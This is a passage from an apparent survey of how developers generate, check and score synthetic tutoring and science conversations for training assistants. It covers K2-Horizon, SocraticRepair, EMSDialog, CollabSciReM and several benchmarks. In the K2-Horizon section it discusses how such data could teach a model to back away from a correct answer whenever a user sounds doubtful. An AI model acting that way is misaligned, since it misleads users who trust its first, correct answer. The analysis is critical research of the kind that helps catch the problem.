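To make a training example, the developers of *K2-Horizon* turn the simulated student into the assistant. Its reasoning and answers become the assistant's messages, and the teacher's hints become the user's. (They also reject any record in which the assistant calls itself by another model's name.) Let $q$ be the question about the ketone, $s_1$ the first attempt, $h$ the hint and $s_2$ the revision. With the usual masking of the user's messages, the loss is

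$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(s_1 \mid q) - \log p_\theta(s_2 \mid q, s_1, h)$$

The second term is the reason for generating the dialogue. It trains the model to use a hint that doesn't contain the answer to find and repair the faulty step in its earlier work. But the first term trains the model to give the wrong answer when it first sees the question, so a user who asks about the ketone and accepts the first reply is left with the wrong answer.

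The developers accept wrong attempts throughout their training data. They argue that each document is a collection of thousands of small lessons, one per token, and that an error spoils only a few of them. A solution that reaches a wrong answer still contains valid steps, notation and techniques, and discarding it would also make the data less varied. They add that unverified records can teach useful habits, including how to recover from errors. They generally trained on everything first, only occasionally filtering for correctness, and repeated the correct records in the final phase.

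This argument is reasonable for scattered errors, because correct examples of the same kind will outnumber them. It is weaker for errors a teacher model makes regularly. If Qwen often reduces esters that should stay intact, the same wrong first attempt will appear in many dialogues, and the correction will always come after a hint. Repeating the correct records may not help much, since a dialogue that ends correctly can still begin with a mistake.

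How much harm this does depends on how many first attempts are wrong. *K2-Horizon* gives no figure for the science dialogues, but it gives one for an earlier set of 8.1 million mathematics dialogues that the developers made for pre-training. GPT-OSS-120B, another open model, played both student and teacher. Although the developers chose problems with long solutions, the teacher accepted the first attempt in roughly 50–80% of dialogues, and the typical dialogue had only one student turn. Those accepted first attempts are just ordinary solved problems, and only the remaining dialogues, roughly 20–50%, contained any correction.

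The number of corrections also depended on the teacher's reasoning effort. With the student set to medium effort, dialogues averaged 1.4 to 1.9 student turns with a high-effort teacher and 3.3 with a low-effort one. The developers did not check whether the extra turns came from real mistakes or from teachers that failed to recognise a correct answer. The second possibility is worrying because such a dialogue would show an assistant giving the right answer and then backing away from that answer after an objection.

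Even a perfect teacher could encourage this habit. The simulated teacher gives a hint only when the answer is wrong, and otherwise the conversation ends, so a follow-up question from the user in the training data nearly always means that the assistant has made a mistake. Real users don't have the reference answer and often question correct answers. A model could learn from these dialogues to back down whenever someone sounds doubtful, which is the opposite of what TutorChat's weak students seemed to teach. Adding dialogues in which the user wrongly challenges a correct answer would be an obvious remedy. *K2-Horizon* does not test whether the Socratic dialogues cause the problem.

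The simplest way for developers to keep the revision without teaching the mistake is to mask the first attempt. Mellum2's developers do this by training their reasoning model on the last turn only. This also removes accepted intermediate steps from the loss, unless someone marks which turns are correct.

Another method removes the mistake from the record. *K2-Horizon* describes this for coding and other tasks that a program can check. A second model, the advisor, sees the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the solver is about to submit its work, the advisor reviews the draft and can have it discarded. The solver then tries again, starting from a short cue about what it overlooked. The cue doesn't give away the solution, and it is worded as the solver's own thought when the model allows it. Only the new version enters the training record. A model trained on such records can learn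 to question its work before a user objects, whereas a Socratic dialogue teaches it to respond after the objection.

The solver completed 54.1% of 168,990 tasks alone, and 73.0% after retrying its failures with the advisor. A second attempt without the advisor would also have solved some of the failed tasks, so the advisor accounts for less than the full 18.9-point gain. On science and mathematics tasks, where the solver alone already succeeded 87.4% of the time, the gain was only 2.7 points.

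*K2-Horizon* does not show whether the Socratic dialogues helped, because it reports no comparison between models trained with and without them. The dialogues were about half of one percent of the 106 million documents and records prepared for the later stages of training, so even a useful contribution would be hard to see in the final scores. The largest model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 70.7 to 84.9 over four stages of training, but the developers also changed the data and the context length during those stages. Expert-level science remained the model's main weakness. It scored 32.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while the open model GLM-5.2 scored 41.1.

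### Learning from the tutor's turns

A developer can instead train on the tutor's turns. In the ketone example, the model would learn to write the question about sodium borohydride, with the student's wrong first attempt as context. This is the natural choice for a teaching assistant. It also avoids training the model to make the student's mistakes, though the model could still learn any mistakes the tutor makes.

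Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026), in *SocraticRepair*, used this arrangement to train a tutor that helps people debug Python programs. They took buggy programs from four existing datasets and had GPT-5-mini play both the learner and the tutor. Both roles could see the corrected code, so the learner had to pretend not to understand. The researchers gave it a profile with one to five misconceptions to keep its false beliefs consistent.

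They also chose the learner's behavior on each turn at random. A "receptive" learner was correct 40% of the time and incorrect 20% of the time, while a "persistent" one was correct 25% of the time and incorrect 35% of the time. The rest of the time, learners asked questions, showed understanding, got confused or wandered off the subject. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked the messages and could have them regenerated up to three times. A dialogue ended when the learner's code passed its tests and the learner had shown an understanding of every point in a teaching plan. Requiring both is sensible because a learner can fix a program by luck.

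This produced 1,213 dialogues about 419 programs. Kopytskyi and colleagues turned each tutor message into a separate example and removed inconsistent ones, leaving 8,183. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, computing the loss only on the tutor's output. That output included a judgement of the learner's state and of which points the learner had now understood, followed by the reply. They also trained the same model to write the teaching plans.

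The tutor learned to delay giving the solution. In 159 test conversations about 53 new programs, it gave the solution too early in 12.6% of conversations, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o, even though its conversations were longer (8.0 rounds against 5.0) and gave it more opportunities to do so. An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) also scored its questions higher, at 1.63 out of 2 against 1.45.

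The trained tutor was weaker at programming. GPT-4o's messages were more often technically correct (1.86 against 1.79), even though the trained tutor worked from plans that GPT-4o had written and another model had checked. Of the 52 valid plans that the trained tutor wrote itself, 41 contained a technical error. Training on a tutor's turns evidently taught the manner of tutoring much better than the knowledge it requires.

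The comparison also favours the trained tutor because GPT-5-mini played the learner in the test conversations as well as in the thousands of training dialogues, with the same three kinds of behaviour. Kopytskyi and colleagues did not test the Qwen model without fine-tuning, which would have shown how much the dialogues contributed. They also did not test the tutor with people, and they acknowledge that real learners may behave differently.

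### How closely simulated speakers resemble real ones

That difference matters more for some uses than for others. In *K2-Horizon*, the simulated student stands in for the assistant, so it doesn't need to resemble a person. The simulated teacher's hints become the user's messages, so the teacher does stand in for a person. In SocraticRepair, the learner needs to be realistic, because if it makes mistakes that people don't make, the tutor practises correcting the wrong things.

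Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured the realism of simulated students directly. They used nearly 2,000 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school pupils with multiple-choice mathematics problems. For each turn in the test chats, a model read the real conversation so far and wrote what the pupil might say next. The researchers compared its message with the pupil's actual one in seven ways:

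- whether it performed the same kind of act, such as giving an answer or asking for information;
- whether it was right when the pupil was right and wrong when the pupil was wrong;
- whether it contained the same error, if the pupil had made one;
- whether it implied the same change in the pupil's knowledge, as estimated by another model;
- how similar it was in meaning;
- how much of the wording it shared;
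- how likely it made the human tutor's real next message.

Some of the models only received instructions. The researchers trained other, much smaller models on the pupils' turns in 1,147 of the chats. They trained some of these further with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two messages, here the one with the higher average score on the measures above. The table gives the first three measures as percentages.

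| Simulated student | Same kind of act | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 50.0 | 59.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1, with a personality profile | 52.7 | 60.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6 | 58.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the whole chat | 51.0 | 67.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on pupils' turns | 66.7 | 56.7 | 6.6 |
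| The same, after preference optimisation | 68.4 | 57.6 | 5.3 |

When a real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions reproduced it about one time in 45. Giving the model a summary of the pupil's behaviour in advance raised the rate, but it stayed below one in five. The prompted models' advantage on correctness is mostly misleading, because they nearly always gave correct answers and most pupils did too, so the two often agreed.

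The fine-tuned models were better on five of the seven measures, despite being much smaller than GPT-4.1. Three people with experience of teaching mathematics then judged 190 turns and largely agreed with this result. They found the same kind of act in 79% of messages from the best fine-tuned model and 61% of those from GPT-4.1 with simple instructions, but they found the same error in only 6% and 4%, respectively.

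This is a strict test because a pupil could plausibly say several things at any point. Nobody could score 100%, and Scarlatos and colleagues do not know the highest possible score. A simulated student could be realistic overall without predicting each message, but the prompted ones weren't. They asked for information too often, and they rarely just acknowledged what the tutor said or went off topic. Pupils wrote 4.1 words per message on average, while GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9 even after seeing a real chat as an example. The fine-tuned model's messages were too short, at 2.3 words. It also sounded much the same from one pupil to the next, though some real pupils were talkative and others seemed helpless throughout.

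SocraticRepair's design partly addresses this. Its random choice of behaviour makes the learner wrong fairly often, and the bugs in the programs were not invented for the dialogues. But a prompted model still writes the learner's explanations of those bugs, and the personality profiles in the table suggest that describing a learner does little to make its errors realistic.

Simulated conversations also differ from real ones in their language. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) examines TinyDialogues, a 2024 set of conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the parts of both a child and the people around them. It compares conversations for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15 with transcripts of real talk in families, in classrooms and between adults. The vocabulary was fairly close, but the sentence structure differed. Between 31% and 46%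 of real utterances were fragments without a verb phrase, such as "the red one", compared with 5% or less in the synthetic conversations for children aged 5 and over. Utterances with two or more verb phrases made up 51–83% of the synthetic conversations and 9–27% of the real ones.

Consecutive turns in the synthetic conversations were also too similar. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, they scored between 0.38 and 0.49, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 in the real conversations. People change the subject, answer half a question or go back to something from earlier, and a model trained only on orderly dialogues gets little practice at following these shifts.

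These figures can't be applied directly to scientific assistants, because they compare text from an older model with transcribed speech, and people write to a chatbot more carefully than they talk at home. But the pupils in the tutoring study were typing, and they were also terse and informal. When a tutor asked one pupil to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes". GPT-5 mini's simulated reply was a punctuated sentence that named the option.

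Training on real conversations seems to correct the style fairly easily. Bunzeck and Padovani fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5% of the examples they prepared from real family transcripts. In 250 new conversations, 39.4% of the model's utterances were fragments and 8.6% had two or more verb phrases, both close to the figures for real families. They call this a pilot and report only one kind of measurement, so the conversations may not make much sense. The study described earlier that trained user simulators on real chatbot logs follows the same approach.

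Students' errors are harder to imitate. In the tutoring study, preference optimisation slightly improved most measures but lowered the share of matching errors, probably because the fine-tuned model produced so few realistic mistakes to choose from. A developer who wanted a simulated chemistry student with believable misconceptions would need many real conversations with chemistry students, which are scarce.

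## Checking and scoring conversations before training

A generated conversation can sound realistic and still be wrong, so developers try to catch errors before the student model learns them. Some discard bad conversations or have a model revise them. Others score several versions and train the student model to favour the higher-scoring ones.

### The errors to catch

The best-known error is the invented fact. Pu, Lin and Chen (2025), in *Mechanisms of Matter*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of materials-science papers. One question used the term "interfacial energetics", which did not appear in the abstract. The term is plausible, so a reader without the abstract would have little reason to object.

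To remove invented terms, Pu and colleagues gave language models the roles of worker, reviewer and critic. Over four rounds of discussion, the models replaced one invented term with "interfacial interaction". An automatic measure of how closely the questions matched their sources in meaning rose from 0.847 to 0.867. This is only weak evidence that the models invented fewer terms, because one wrong term among dozens of right ones hardly changes the measure. People checked only 40 questions, which they rated about 4 out of 5. The questions were for a test, but developers generate training conversations from papers in much the same way.

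Omitted facts get less attention, though they may be more common. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) turned ambulance records into conversations. In one experiment, they gave a model the correct list of medical concepts in each of 43 records and had it plan a conversation in a single attempt. Nearly all the concepts in the plans (98.4%) were in the records, but the plans included only 71.7% of the records' concepts. Omissions are hard to spot because the remaining sentences can all be correct. But if the medics in the training conversations often fail to ask about allergies, the student model learns to skip the question too.

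A conversation can also contradict itself. An assistant might advise a researcher to exclude diabetic patients from a trial and then, two turns later, propose a separate analysis of the diabetic patients. Each answer is reasonable on its own, so checking one turn at a time would miss the contradiction.

The last kind of error is a fluent answer with weak justification. In an example from *CollabSciReM*, a researcher asks a model for key studies on certain scanner settings. The model gives a title and a journal, then a volume number in the next turn. But it writes "Insert DOI here" in place of the article's permanent identifier, which leaves the researcher little to check.

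### Checking the final answer

If a question has a known answer, the simplest check is to compare the model's answer with it. *SciInstruct* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used this check when adding worked solutions to about 257,000 questions from textbooks and problem sets, most of which came with only an answer. GPT-4 solved each question, then judged in a separate prompt whether the result was correct. If it wasn't, GPT-4 looked for its mistake and tried again. For questions it still got wrong, it received the true answer as a hint.

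This catches wrong answers but not wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. The hint makes such reasoning more likely, as it can with the reaction yields in *K2-Horizon*. To address this, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to score the solutions and removed the lowest-scoring 10%. This raised a 6-billion-parameter student's average score on science and mathematics tests only from 46.0 to 46.5. Training on the dataset also lowered the student's score on a coding test from 55.8 to 45.0.

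Developers have since differed in how much they check. As the previous section described, *K2-Horizon* trained mostly on unverified records and repeated the correct ones at the end. *EMSDialog* and *CollabSciReM*, also from 2026, check much more of the conversation than its final answer.

### EMSDialog: revising until the rules pass

An ambulance record is a good source for automatic checking because it lists symptoms, measurements, drugs and procedures that a program can look for in the conversation. Ge and colleagues used 4,414 records from a US ambulance agency, with identifying details removed. Qwen3-32B, an open model, turned each record into a conversation among medics, the patient, bystanders and a dispatcher. The conversations averaged more than 100 messages.

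The procedure has five steps:

1. *Extract.* A program collects the medical concepts in the record. It reads the structured fields directly and uses a medical dictionary to find terms in the medic's written notes.
2. *Plan.* The model writes a sequence of topics and attaches evidence from the record to each. Two programs check the plan for missing or invented concepts and for topics in the wrong order. The model revises the plan until it passes.
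3. *Generate.* The model writes the conversation from the plan, and the same programs check it. Again, the model revises until it passes.
4. *Refine.* The model makes the conversation more natural. If the record calls a patient combative, for example, the patient should shout or resist, without a medic announcing that the patient is combative.
5. *Check again.* The two programs check the refined conversation, and an LLM judge compares its style with rules that an expert in emergency medicine wrote. The model revises up to five times.

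The comparison of concepts is simple. Let $S$ be the set of concepts in the record and $T$ the set in the conversation. Two concepts match if their wording is identical or if a model trained on clinical text gives them a similarity of at least 0.8. The errors are then

$$\text{missing} = \{s \in S : s \text{ matches nothing in } T\}$$

$$\text{invented} = \{t \in T : t \text{ matches nothing in } S\}$$

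Suppose a record contains chest pain, aspirin, hypertension and a penicillin allergy, while the conversation mentions chest pain, aspirin, high blood pressure and nausea. Chest pain and aspirin match exactly, and "hypertension" should be similar enough to "high blood pressure" to match too. The program then flags the penicillin allergy as missing and the nausea as invented.

The topic check uses a list of which topics may follow which, and also depends on how conscious the patient is. With a comatose patient, the medics must deal with airway, breathing and circulation before they ask anyone about medical history.

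The checks did not remove every error, partly because the last stage stops after five revisions even if errors remain. An emergency-medicine professional examined one conversation for each of the 43 diagnoses in the data. About 91% of the concepts in these conversations matched the records, and they included about 83% of the concepts in the records. The figures for NoteChat, an earlier method in which several models also write and revise medical conversations, were 80% and 74%.

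Ge and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models to diagnose a patient during the conversation. After each message, the model either names a diagnosis or waits for more evidence. They tested the models on 60 real conversations. The last column below gives an average measure of how many diagnosis changes were unnecessary, so lower is better.

| Student | Training conversations | First diagnosis correct (%) | Final diagnosis correct (%) | Unnecessary changes (%) |
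|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 89 real | 48.8 | 58.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Synthetic | 67.2 | 69.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Both | 72.2 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89 real | 60.0 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Synthetic | 74.7 | 78.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 76.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 |

These results are for students that also practised on conversations cut off a few messages early. Without that practice, the order was the same.

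The synthetic conversations clearly helped, but the comparison with real ones is uneven. There were about 50 times as many synthetic conversations, and they covered 43 diagnoses. The 89 real conversations covered only five, while the test covered nine, so the students trained on real data alone had never seen an example of at least four. The table does show that adding a few real conversations helps. They made up only about 2% of the combined set but raised final accuracy by 4.7 points for the larger student and 6.1 for the smaller one.

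The larger student also got slightly more final diagnoses right than its teacher, Qwen3-32B without any training (83.6% against 80.6%). The gap was much wider for first diagnoses (76.8% against 63.9%) because the untrained teacher tended to guess too early.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the checking. When Qwen3-32B wrote the conversations from a plain prompt, with no plan or checks, the larger student still reached 72.2%. It reached 76.1% with NoteChat's conversations and 78.9% with EMSDialog's. One test conversation is worth 1.7 points, so EMSDialog's lead over NoteChat is fewer than two conversations. The smaller student had better final accuracy with conversations written from a prompt with some rules and one real example than with EMSDialog's (72.5% against 69.4%). EMSDialog's advantage was more consistent on unnecessary changes, where it beat every other synthetic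 set with both students.

Ge and colleagues also tried each check separately, and the concept check was the most useful for diagnosis. With the topic check alone, the conversations were in good order, but LLM judges found only 81% of messages consistent with the record, compared with 93% with the concept check alone.

### CollabSciReM: scoring whole conversations

A conversation about how to design a study is harder to check this way, because it has no list of facts it must contain. Two good assistants could recommend different methods. *CollabSciReM* therefore scores conversations with a language model and trains the student to favour the higher-scoring ones.

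The 8,620 training conversations come from 700 pairs of research questions and published methods. GPT-4o-mini played both the researcher and the assistant. As the researcher, it had to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes. As the assistant, it had to ask about missing details and keep its answers concise.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, then scored the conversations. If $\tau$ is a conversation and $g$ is the researcher's goal, the total reward has three parts:

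$$R^*(\tau \mid g) = R_{\text{gen}} + R_{\text{sci}} + R_{\text{struct}}$$

The parts cover conversational quality, scientific rigour and structural efficiency. Written out with their weights, they are

$$R_{\text{gen}} = 1.3\,\text{accuracy} + 0.9\,\text{completeness} + 0.4\,\text{clarity} + 0.3\,\text{interactivity}$$

$$R_{\text{sci}} = 0.8\,\text{justification} + 0.6\,\text{logical flow} + 0.3\,\text{novelty}$$

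$$R_{\text{struct}} = 0.2\,\text{format} - 0.4 \times 0.001 \times \text{number of tokens}$$

Accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the other qualities can also score 0.5. The last term is a penalty for length. Suppose an assistant adds 200 tokens of reasons to a recommendation, and its justification score rises from 0.5 to 1. The total gains 0.4 for the justification and loses 0.08 for the length, a net gain of 0.32. If the 200 tokens change none of the scores, the total falls by 0.08.

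A reply's value also depends on what happens afterwards. A question about the researcher's budget does little to answer the request, but it may lead to a much better plan two turns later. If $m_j$ is the assistant's reply at turn $j$ and $s_j$ is the conversation before it, the reply's value is the average reward of the conversations that could follow:

$$R_{\text{MR}}(m_j \mid s_j, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\tau \mid g)\right]$$

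Looking far ahead would be expensive, so the calculation covers at most four turns.

Training has two stages. The student first learns from the conversations by supervised fine-tuning. It then goes through a form of preference optimisation called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses pairs of replies. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_w$ the reply with the higher score and $y_l$ the one with the lower score. If $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's current probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those it had before this stage, the loss for a pair is

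$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The first two terms measure how far the student has shifted towards the better reply. The loss is smallest when this shift equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 2.5 at the setting used here, $\beta = 0.2$. This fixed target keeps the shift from growing without limit, which matters because the scores used to build the pairs may be wrong.

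#### Gains and losses

To find out whether the scientific part of the reward mattered, *CollabSciReM* compares three versions of each student. One is the original model. The other two were trained on the same conversations, one with a general reward that covers only accuracy, interactivity and length, and the other with the full reward. The scores are percentages except on MT-Bench-STEM, where an LLM judge gives up to 10 points.

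| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | General reward | Full reward | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | General reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 22.56 | 29.97 | 31.65 | 29.46 | 28.96 | 33.50 |
| MMLU (validation set) | 48.97 | 57.26 | 57.63 | 65.99 | 64.53 | 64.27 |
| TheoremQA | 19.28 | 16.73 | 17.49 | 27.80 | 24.63 | 25.12 |
| MINT | 47.11 | 43.41 | 36.86 | 66.07 | 68.59 | 69.63 |
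| MT-Bench-STEM | 6.83 | 7.02 | 7.15 | 7.91 | 7.67 | 7.85 |

The largest gain was Llama's nine points on GPQA Diamond. Most of it also appeared with the general reward, so the scientific part can account for less than two points. The starting score is also suspicious, because the original Llama scored below the roughly 25% that guessing among GPQA's four options would give. Its answers averaged 1,644 tokens, and some may have reached the 4,096-token limit or never named an option clearly. After training, the average was 611 tokens, so part of the gain may come from finishing the answer. *CollabSciReM* gives a similar explanation for a smaller Llama's gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

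Both students got worse at TheoremQA, a test of applying mathematical theorems. Llama also lost ten points on MINT, which measures how often a model solves a problem within five turns. That loss is worrying because the method is meant to improve multi-turn work, although Qwen gained 3.6 points on the same test. The training conversations were about research methods and contained little mathematics, which may explain the TheoremQA results but not why Llama got worse on MINT while Qwen improved.

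Removing parts of the reward helps to explain Llama's results:

| Reward used to train Llama | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per GPQA answer | TheoremQA | MINT | MT-Bench-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 31.65 | 611 | 17.49 | 36.86 | 7.15 |
| Without scientific rigour | 29.63 | 552 | 15.93 | 40.59 | 6.81 |
| Without structural efficiency | 23.06 | 1,966 | 18.52 | 48.30 | 6.58 |
| Without conversational quality | 31.14 | 511 | 15.62 | 40.74 | 6.92 |
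| Full, with all weights multiplied by 0.7 | 31.31 | 580 | 16.73 | 41.78 | 7.14 |

Without the structural part, Llama's answers became very long and almost all of the GPQA gain disappeared, but the MINT score recovered to slightly above the original model's. Short answers therefore seem to have helped Llama on multiple-choice science and hurt it when it had to work through a problem. Qwen's answers on MINT also became about half as long, yet its score rose, so shorter answers don't always lower MINT scores.

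Removing scientific rigour from the reward lowered the GPQA score by two points, less than the variation between repeated runs of that version. The drops on TheoremQA and MT-Bench-STEM are somewhat better evidence that rewarding rigour helped.

The last row multiplies every weight by 0.7. This leaves the order of the conversations unchanged, and the training pairs depend only on that order, so the two students should be nearly the same. However, their MINT scores differ by five points. *CollabSciReM* treats the small changes on the other tests as a sign of robustness. The change on MINT looks more like ordinary variation between training runs, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. If so, only large differences on that test are informative, and Llama's ten-point loss is probably large enough to be real.

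#### What judges and experts preferred

None of these tests measures whether an assistant gives good advice about research, so *CollabSciReM* also introduces SciQuality, which uses 300 papers excluded from the training data. A simulated researcher discusses each paper's question with each of two assistants for four turns, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro compares the two conversations. This judge comes from a different family than the model that scored the training data, which lowers the risk of preference leakage. It compares each pair in both orders, and an assistant wins only if the judge chooses it both times; otherwise the result is a tie.

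With Llama-3.1-8B, the full reward beat the general one in 65.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Both models averaged 474 tokens per turn, so length can't explain the difference. This result is the best evidence that the scientific part of the reward improved the advice. The full reward also won with the other three students, two of which had only about 3 billion parameters.

Training did not, however, make the models better than their originals on this test. One 3-billion-parameter student roughly tied with its original, and the other three won only 33.5% to 45.5% of comparisons. The original models' answers were 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers. The instructions said that extra text should count only if it added valid science, but that may not have removed the bias. Longer answers can also contain more useful advice. The paper does not compare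 the trained and original models at equal length, so it is hard to know how much of the judges' preference came from this bias.

A blind study of 25 people with graduate degrees gave more favourable results. Each person discussed a scientific problem with three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the original, one trained only for accuracy and interactivity, and one trained with the full reward. The full-reward version had the highest average scores for logical justification (6.6 out of 10) and novelty (2.76 out of 5). Its lead over the second version was statistically significant for novelty but not for justification.

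Participants rated 52% of its responses as free of invented facts, compared with 44% for the second version and 40% for the original. If each person gave one rating per model, that is 13, 11 and 10 people, a difference too small to show that the method reduces invention. Participants saw invented facts in about half of even the best model's responses.

### The case for expert data

In *SciRIFF* (2025), Wadden, Shi and colleagues write that it is "sensible to exhaust available human-annotated resources" before turning to potentially noisy synthetic data. Scientists had already spent years labelling papers for other purposes, for example by marking which sentences support a claim. Wadden and colleagues turned collections of these labelled papers into 137,000 examples covering 54 tasks. They wrote the instruction templates themselves, and a second author checked each one.

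After training on this data, Llama 3.1-8B averaged 62.8 on nine tasks that were not in the training set, compared with 40.0 after training on general instructions alone. GPT-5 scored 61.1. Much of the gain came from tasks that require extracting information in a strict format, so Llama was partly learning the output format. Its score for summarising papers fell from 80.8 to 68.5.

Wadden and colleagues also compared their own expert-written instructions with ones that GPT-4o wrote. Student models scored an average of 62.8 with the experts' instructions and 28.0 with GPT-4o's. However, the two scores come from different versions of the test, because each model was tested with the same style of instructions as in its training data. The comparison also provides little evidence about synthetic answers, because people had supplied the underlying annotations in both cases.

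Earlier evidence pointed the same way but less strongly. In *SciTune*, Horawalavithana, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on figures, captions and related paragraphs from scientific papers, and then on the practice questions from ScienceQA, a school science test. The model scored 90.0% on the test questions. LLaVA, a model of the same size trained on more data, including synthetic conversations, scored 90.9%. A smaller amount of human-written material therefore worked about as well, though the two models also differed in other ways.

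The main weakness of this case is the shortage of recorded expert conversations. Wadden and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset does not include chat-style exchanges with a research assistant. Training a model to extract a drug's name from an abstract is useful, but it doesn't teach the model to notice that a researcher has changed the goal of a study.

New expert data is also expensive. Participants in *CollabSciReM*'s study earned an average of $22.19 an hour and typically took about half an hour to test and rate three models. At that pace and wage, one rating for each of the 8,620 training conversations would take roughly 1,400 hours and cost $31,000. A large company could afford that, but each conversation would have only one person's opinion, and specialists would charge more.

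A compromise is to collect a few expert judgements and train a model to extend them. Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment*, tried this with conversations about medical images. Clinicians chose between pairs of answers from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V then rated many more answers using criteria from the clinicians, such as missing information and lack of medical precision. The model produced 400 preferences for every human one.

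Cui and colleagues trained a small selection model on this mixture and varied the weight of the human preferences. The best weight was 400, which gave the two sources equal influence overall. At that weight, the selection model agreed with clinicians on 66.7% of test examples, compared with 61.6% when every preference counted equally. Even 66.7% is only modestly better than guessing, and the results rose and fell as the weight increased, so 400 may not reliably be the best weight.

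The selected data still produced a good student. Trained on only the top-ranked conversations, 10% as much data as LLaVA-Med used, the student scored 63.1 in open conversation about images, while LLaVA-Med scored 57.9. But GPT-4V had seen the images when it wrote the training conversations, and LLaVA-Med's teacher had not, so selection can't explain the whole difference. The student's score rose to 68.3 with 80% of the full amount of data and 68.6 with all of it, which suggests that the last fifth added little but did no harm. By 2026, *CollabSciReM* had dropped experts from the scoring and gave their cost as one of the reasons.

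### What each kind of check misses

Rule-based checks can only compare what they extract. In the 43 cases that Ge and colleagues annotated by hand, the extraction program found 62% of the medical concepts, and 74% of what it reported was correct. In a separate test, the comparison step caught 86% of invented concepts and 85% of missing ones. But that test started from concepts the program had already extracted, so it left out any the program had failed to extract.

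A set of concepts also doesn't show how they fit together. A conversation can contain all the right terms even if the medic gives aspirin before asking about allergies, or if the penicillin allergy belongs to the patient's husband. A conversation in which the patient reports an allergy in one message and denies it in another could pass too. And because the check uses the ambulance crew's record as the standard, it won't catch any mistakes the crew wrote down.

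An LLM judge can detect some of these problems, but it also makes errors. When Ge and colleagues examined the criticisms from their style judge, 77% were correct. Most of the wrong ones flagged something the rules allowed, and some cited rules that did not exist. One criticism was that the dispatcher should have given exact patient details in the first message, which no rule required. A model that revises a good conversation to address a wrong criticism could make it worse.

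LLM judges can also miss what is obvious to a professional. Ge and colleagues' expert found only 35% of NoteChat's messages realistic, while the judges accepted 78%. For EMSDialog's own conversations, the expert and the judges agreed at about 90%. So a judge that agrees with an expert on one set of conversations may be badly wrong about another.

The wording of the scoring instructions also matters. In *CollabSciReM*, the justification prompt allows half marks for an answer with invented citations but none for an answer without reasons or references. Justification has a weight of 0.8, so the invented citations are worth 0.4 points. SciQuality's instructions correct this by counting invented references against the assistant. The accuracy prompt in *CollabSciReM* compares the answer with the original paper's method, so GPT-5-mini could mark a sound alternative as wrong. SciQuality's instructions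 are better here too, because they state that the paper's method is only one valid approach.

Experts are better at recognising such alternatives, but they see very little of the data. Only one professional evaluated EMSDialog, reading about 1% of its conversations, so we can't tell how far another expert would have agreed. Experts also need the source to find omissions. Without the patient's record, a physician can approve every line of a conversation about chest pain and not know that it omits a penicillin allergy. Participants in the *CollabSciReM* study had about ten minutes per model, including the conversation itself, which left little time to look up a reference that seemed plausible.

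## What extra turns add and how a strong teacher can harm a student

Conversations take more work to generate and check than single questions with answers, so developers need to know whether the extra turns teach a student model anything. Current models do have room to improve in conversation. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 cases from medical exams and a medical journal. Each model diagnosed the cases both from the patient's full record and in a consultation, where it started with a short note and questioned a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in the consultations. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and even the best model, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72% to 42%.

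Part of this drop was unavoidable, because nobody learns everything in a record by asking questions. But although at least 90% of most models' questions were relevant, the models uncovered only 10% to 37% of the recorded information, and accuracy usually stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 wrong diagnoses from three of the models and found that in 40% of them, the model hedged or spoke generally about further tests even when it had enough evidence. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 hard cases and were right 48% of the time, in about 7 turns, while five of the models averaged 27% in about 12.

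Scores also decline over the course of real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026) used 2,437 online threads in which patients asked physicians follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 16.2 points lower on the third. After one wrong answer, models were 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to give another. They may have been building on their mistakes, but some threads are also harder than others, and third questions may be harder than first ones.

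### TurnWise: the same question with and without a conversation

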